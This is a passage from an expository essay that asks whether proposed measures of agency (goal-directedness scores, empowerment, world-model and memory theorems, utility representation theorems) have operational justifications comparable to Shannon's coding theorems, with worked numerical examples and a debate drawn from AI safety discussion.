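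This definition comes with an experimental test and an algorithm for finding agents in data, and it does not depend on a reward chosen in advance. But a rat that relearns a maze and an engineer who redesigns a power station both qualify as agents, and the definition does not rank them. Because it gives only a yes-or-no answer, it has no numerical limit at which an achievability result and a converse could meet.

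MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, do provide a number. They ask how well one could predict a system's choices knowing only its goal, in the form of a utility function, and how successfully it pursues that goal. For each level of success, the prediction q is the most random behaviour that achieves it. The score is

max over q of E[Σ log₂(q(choice) × number of options)],

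where the sum covers the system's decisions and the average E is over its actual behaviour. This is the advantage, in bits, of the best such prediction over treating all options as equally likely.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and goes one way or the other. These are the scores when the goal is to get the cheese.

| Behaviour | Gets the cheese | Score in bits |
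| --- | --- | --- |
| Always goes to the cheese | 100% | 1 |
| Goes to the cheese nine times in ten | 90% | 0.531 |
| Turns at random | 50% | 0 |
| Always turns left | 50% | 0 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0% | 1 |

The source-coding theorem lets us interpret the numbers in the last column as binary digits saved. Someone who already knows where the cheese is needs one binary digit to record each of the mouse's choices, and a code based on the mouse's goal reduces this by the number in the last column. The score therefore measures how much the goal helps to describe the mouse's choices, rather than how often the mouse gets the cheese, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that one could argue for a negative score in such a case.

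The score also depends on who chooses the goal. If any utility function is allowed, the fourth mouse also scores 1 bit, because a preference for left turns predicts its behaviour perfectly. The scores do not always add. A mouse that gets the cheese 60 per cent of the time scores 0.029, and adding the 90-per-cent mouse's score gives 0.560. But if the goal is the total amount of cheese the two mice get, the pair scores only 0.377, because the most random way to get that total has each mouse succeeding 75 per cent of the time.

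### Frames of reference

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues (2025) doubt that any of these questions has an answer until an observer has made some choices. They start from a definition by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, which requires an agent to be a distinct individual, be the source of its own actions, have goals or norms, and adapt. A thermostat has a goal if the set temperature counts as its own goal, but not if the goal belongs to the householder. Whether it acts by itself depends on whether one draws the boundary around the thermostat, the whole heating system or the house. Abel and colleagues expect the same difficulty for other definitions of agency.

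A measure can depend on a frame of reference and still be a good one. Entropy depends on the probabilities assigned to a source, but if the true distribution is p and the code is designed for q, the relative entropy D(p‖q) gives exactly how many extra bits per symbol are needed on average. Qian defends value similarly, comparing it with motion, which is relative to an observer but obeys laws that relate one observer's measurements to another's. No such law relates two observers' judgements about the thermostat.

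### Measures built from mutual information

Other proposals start from Shannon's own quantities. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) defines "bi-predictability" as

P = I(S, A; S′)/(H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)),

where S is what the agent observes, A its action and S′ the outcome. Suppose a lamp is on or off with equal probability and the agent can flip the switch. If the agent never touches it, the outcome is the same as the starting state, and P is 1/(1 + 0 + 1), or 1/2. If the agent always makes sure that the lamp ends up off, the outcome has no entropy and P is zero. Complete control therefore gets the lowest value, and doing nothing gets the highest value that the formula allows. The paper applies P to passive physical systems too, so a high value need not indicate agency. But then one needs a task to know what a high value is good for.

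*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) classifies systems by how much their processing of new input depends on their own earlier states and outputs. It uses this classification to give only a necessary condition for agency and does not endorse a definition.

Empowerment does much better by the five conditions. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) uses it as one ingredient of agency and gives the formula

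max I(Aⁿ; S_{t+n}), over all p(aⁿ),

where Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions and S_{t+n} is the state of the world after them. This is the capacity of the channel from actions to outcomes. A robot on an open floor that can move one square in any of four directions has an empowerment of 2 bits for one move. In a corner, two of the moves leave it where it is, so only three outcomes are possible and the empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

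The noisy-channel theorem applies directly to empowerment. If the robot returns to the same square after each move, someone who sees only where it ends up can receive messages from it at any rate below its empowerment, but no higher. One can describe this task without mutual information, calculate the limit for small systems, and add the limits for robots that do not affect each other. Empowerment is a clear counterexample to the claim that no measure proposed for agency has a coding theorem.

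Empowerment, though, measures the robot's situation. Because it is a maximum over all action probabilities, it does not depend on what the robot actually does, just as channel capacity does not depend on what the sender actually transmits. A robot whose program never moves it has the same empowerment as one that explores the building, if both have working wheels and start on the same square. Empowerment is a good measure of how much a system could affect, which may be part of what people mean by agency, but it does not depend on whether the system has goals or pursues them.

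### What competent agents must know

Some theorems take an agent's competence as given and deduce what the agent must be like. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that can achieve enough different goals must have learned how its environment works. They assume the following:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and its probabilities do not change. The agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other.
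- A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice among several sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.
- The agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. For every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can then calculate an estimate P̂ with

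|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P and δ are both 0.3, the error is at most 0.077 at a depth of 101 and 0.0077 at a depth of 10,001.

The method infers a probability from the agent's choices between two bets. Suppose that pushing a stiff door opens it 30 per cent of the time, and a researcher wants to learn this from a robot. She gives it a goal that it can achieve either by pressing a blue button and then having the door open at most r times in 100 pushes, or by pressing a red button and then having it open more than r times. When r is 29, red succeeds 54 per cent of the time. When r is 30, blue succeeds 55 per cent of the time. A perfect robot therefore switches from red to blue at 30, and the researcher can infer that the probability is about 0.3. A robot with a δ of 0.3 must still switch at 29, 30 or 31, because any other choice would lower its chance of success by more than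 δ allows.

Richens and colleagues prove, however, that even a perfect agent may reveal nothing about the probabilities if it only cares about the next step, because it then only needs to know which action is best. They also point out that the good regulator theorem of 1970 is weaker than the claim often used to summarize it, "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The theorem proves only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that minimizes entropy responds to each state in a fixed way, which could mean responding to every state with the same action.

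In an experiment, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on records of random behaviour. Agents trained on longer records were competent at deeper goals, and the models recovered from their choices were more accurate. The average error fell roughly as 1/√n. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them, but the method still worked because the agents did well on average.

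This is a kind of operational theorem. It defines competence by success at tasks and gives a procedure that works for every agent and environment meeting its assumptions. One half shows that competence requires a model. The other, easier half is that an accurate model is enough to plan well for any clearly defined goal. But the two halves do not give matching bounds on a single quantity. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, found a different set of goals, each with only two ways to succeed, for which the error falls as (log n)/n. For n = 10,000, that is about 0.0009, compared with 0.01 under the original bound, apart from constant factors. The original bound therefore results from one way of questioning the agent, not from a limit on what its choices reveal.

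Cifuentes also extended the original theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments they cannot fully see. The agent's δ must then be below 1/2, because an agent that picked a button by tossing a coin would succeed at least half as often as the best one. The theorem applies even to an agent that sees nothing. The goals concern the real state of the world and have no deadline, so the agent only has to know which button to press. It can then achieve the goals by wandering at random, without ever knowing that it has succeeded. The theorem would fail if the goals concerned only what the agent observes, because a blind agent could then be perfect without knowing anything about the world. Cifuentes suspects that it may also fail if speed matters.

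### How much depends on the tests

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves that agents need memory, assuming only that they do well on average. Suppose an alarm will sound with probability 0.9 after one series of events and 0.1 after another, that both series are equally common, and that everything looks the same at the end of both. The agent has to bet on whether the alarm will sound. It wins 90 per cent of its bets if it remembers which series it saw, but only half, whatever it does, if it forgets. Forgetting therefore reduces its success rate by 1 − 0.5/0.9, or 44 per cent, and Nayebi's general lower bound gives exactly this figure. In this small case the achievability and converse bounds match, and the agent needs exactly one bit of memory to do as well as possible.

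But the agent needs that bit only because someone tests it on the alarm. Nayebi stresses that different sets of tasks require different internal structure, and that no theorem can show that an agent must track differences that no task depends on. Even an agent's perfect bets may reveal little about the probabilities it assigns, since at even odds it makes the same bet whether the alarm has a 60 or a 90 per cent chance of sounding. To find out which, one has to offer it a choice between betting on the alarm and entering lotteries with various chances of winning.

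In other recent work, too, what an agent must know depends on its task. According to *World Models in Pieces* (2026), an agent may need an accurate model of only those transitions that decide whether it succeeds. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) drops the assumption that someone tells the agent which task or environment it faces, so whatever the agent knows about the world has to be in its memory. Richens and colleagues note that an agent needs to know more about cause and effect to cope with changes to its environment than to pursue new goals in the same environment.

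Each of these theorems concerns a property of agents. The property can be a quantity, such as the accuracy of a model or the number of bits of memory, but it does not measure agency. For example, an atlas may be more accurate than a traveller's mental map, but the atlas is not an agent. Competence is described by two numbers, δ and n, and the theorems do not determine whether an agent that is nearly perfect at short tasks has more or less agency than one that is mediocre at long tasks.

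### Utility functions and avoidable losses

Economists and philosophers have an older way to describe a rational agent. In the 1950s the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if a person's preferences among acts obey certain axioms, she behaves as if she were maximizing the expected value of a utility function. The axioms require, for example, that she can compare any two acts, and that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. If she obeys all the axioms, her choices determine both her probabilities and her utility function, except for the function's zero point and unit.

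This theorem is closer to Shannon's Theorem 2, which derives entropy from axioms, than to his coding theorems. It also does not distinguish degrees of agency, because everyone who obeys the axioms equally has a utility function. Richens and colleagues add that the theorem does not show whether an agent's beliefs are true, and that one may be able to assign beliefs and a utility function even to a system that acts at random. Random action is consistent, for instance, with indifference to every outcome. They also cite evidence from 2024 that AI systems at the time did not obey the axioms.

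Some writers on AI have drawn the stronger conclusion from such theorems that any agent that does not maximize expected utility will needlessly lose something it wants, so sufficiently capable agents will be maximizers. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in 2023 that no theorem shows this. The theorems show that an agent that obeys the axioms can be described as a maximizer, but not that an agent that breaks them must lose anything.

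Suppose an agent cannot compare a trip to Rome with a trip to Oslo, and still could not if either were worth ten dollars less. It swaps a ticket to Rome for one to Oslo, then swaps the Oslo ticket and ten dollars for a ticket to Rome. Each swap seemed acceptable, but the agent now has the same trip it started with and ten dollars less. People usually conclude that it should have been able to compare the two cities. Thornley answers that it can instead follow a simple rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up the Rome ticket, it will refuse to pay ten dollars to get it back, so it avoids the loss while still having no preference between the cities.

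A utility function fitted to an agent's choices can describe what the agent did without identifying a fixed goal. If an agent swaps Rome for Oslo and then stays with Oslo, it looks just like one that prefers Oslo, and an observer could fit a utility function with that preference. But if the agent had begun with Oslo, the same rule would have let it swap for Rome and stay there, and the observer would have fitted the opposite preference. Even if the stronger conclusion were true, it would only separate agents that avoid such losses from those that don't.

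### Is it fair to ask for a theorem?

Agency may be the wrong kind of concept to have a coding theorem. A commenter on *We are confused about agency*, an online essay about a slogan common among AI safety researchers, describes agents as a loose cluster of systems that learn, plan and steer towards narrow targets. Asked to judge a list of examples, the commenter counts a worm, a dog and Amazon as agents, is unsure about a thermostat, and rejects evolution by natural selection. On this view, no single task exists at which all agents are better than non-agents, so there is no task on which to base a measure of agency, and studying the properties of particular systems is more useful.

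Another contributor replies that giving up on precision would hinder efforts to make AI safe. Loose words have also acquired several precise meanings before. "Uncertainty" turned out to cover Shannon's entropy, the min-entropy and several other measures, each with its own task. Agency could divide in the same way, and empowerment and the memory that Nayebi requires may be two of the parts. If so, the cluster view is a good reason not to demand one theorem for the word "agency", but it is still reasonable to ask what task a particular measure is for.

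*We are confused about agency* argues that people have many specific confusions about agents and should work on the ones that matter. Two examples are how to build a system whose knowledge people can read, and what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it. The author compares agency to life, which has general principles such as evolution but also many different mechanisms, and sees no reason to expect an elegant theory of agents with limited time and computing power.

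Critics in the same discussion think this is giving up too early. One compares the situation with physics before Einstein, when a few anomalies pointed to a better understanding of space and time. Another argues that a theory of limited agents should become the theory of ideal agents as the limits disappear. The essay's author replies that this is a requirement on such a theory, not evidence that one exists. Information theory has an example of the pattern, since the formula for short blocks approaches Shannon's capacity as the blocks grow. But Shannon's ideal case already had a coding theorem, while expected utility, the ideal case for agents, has only a representation theorem.

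Another objection is that nobody has set a task for agency comparable to the one Shannon had. Telephone and telegraph companies already wanted to deliver messages accurately over noisy lines, and everyone could tell whether a message had arrived correctly. In the discussion of *We are confused about agency*, the author calls AI safety an engineering problem, like landing on the moon, because the aim is to achieve an effect rather than to understand something. A critic replies that the field has got about as far as the rocket equation, the basic formula for how much fuel a rocket needs, and that most of the remaining work is scientific.

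The objection is partly right, but few engineers before Shannon were looking for the highest reliable rate, because most assumed it was zero. A theorem can help people agree on a problem. It can also come long after the formula, as with von Neumann's quantum entropy, which was defined about seventy years before anyone connected it to a compression task. Most of the definitions of agency above are less than twenty years old, so the lack of a theorem is weak evidence that they will never have one.

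An operational justification still matters to anyone who wants to use the numbers. Kenton and colleagues can fairly decline to give one, since they offer a test for agency and not an amount. A score that ranks agents does need one, especially when, as with Legg and Hutter's, changing the programming language can reverse the ranking. One contributor to *We are confused about agency* wants to design an agent as a nuclear engineer designs a power station, knowing in advance how much energy and radiation it will produce and how it might fail. The engineer uses separate figures for these questions and doesn't need to measure the degree to which the station is nuclear.
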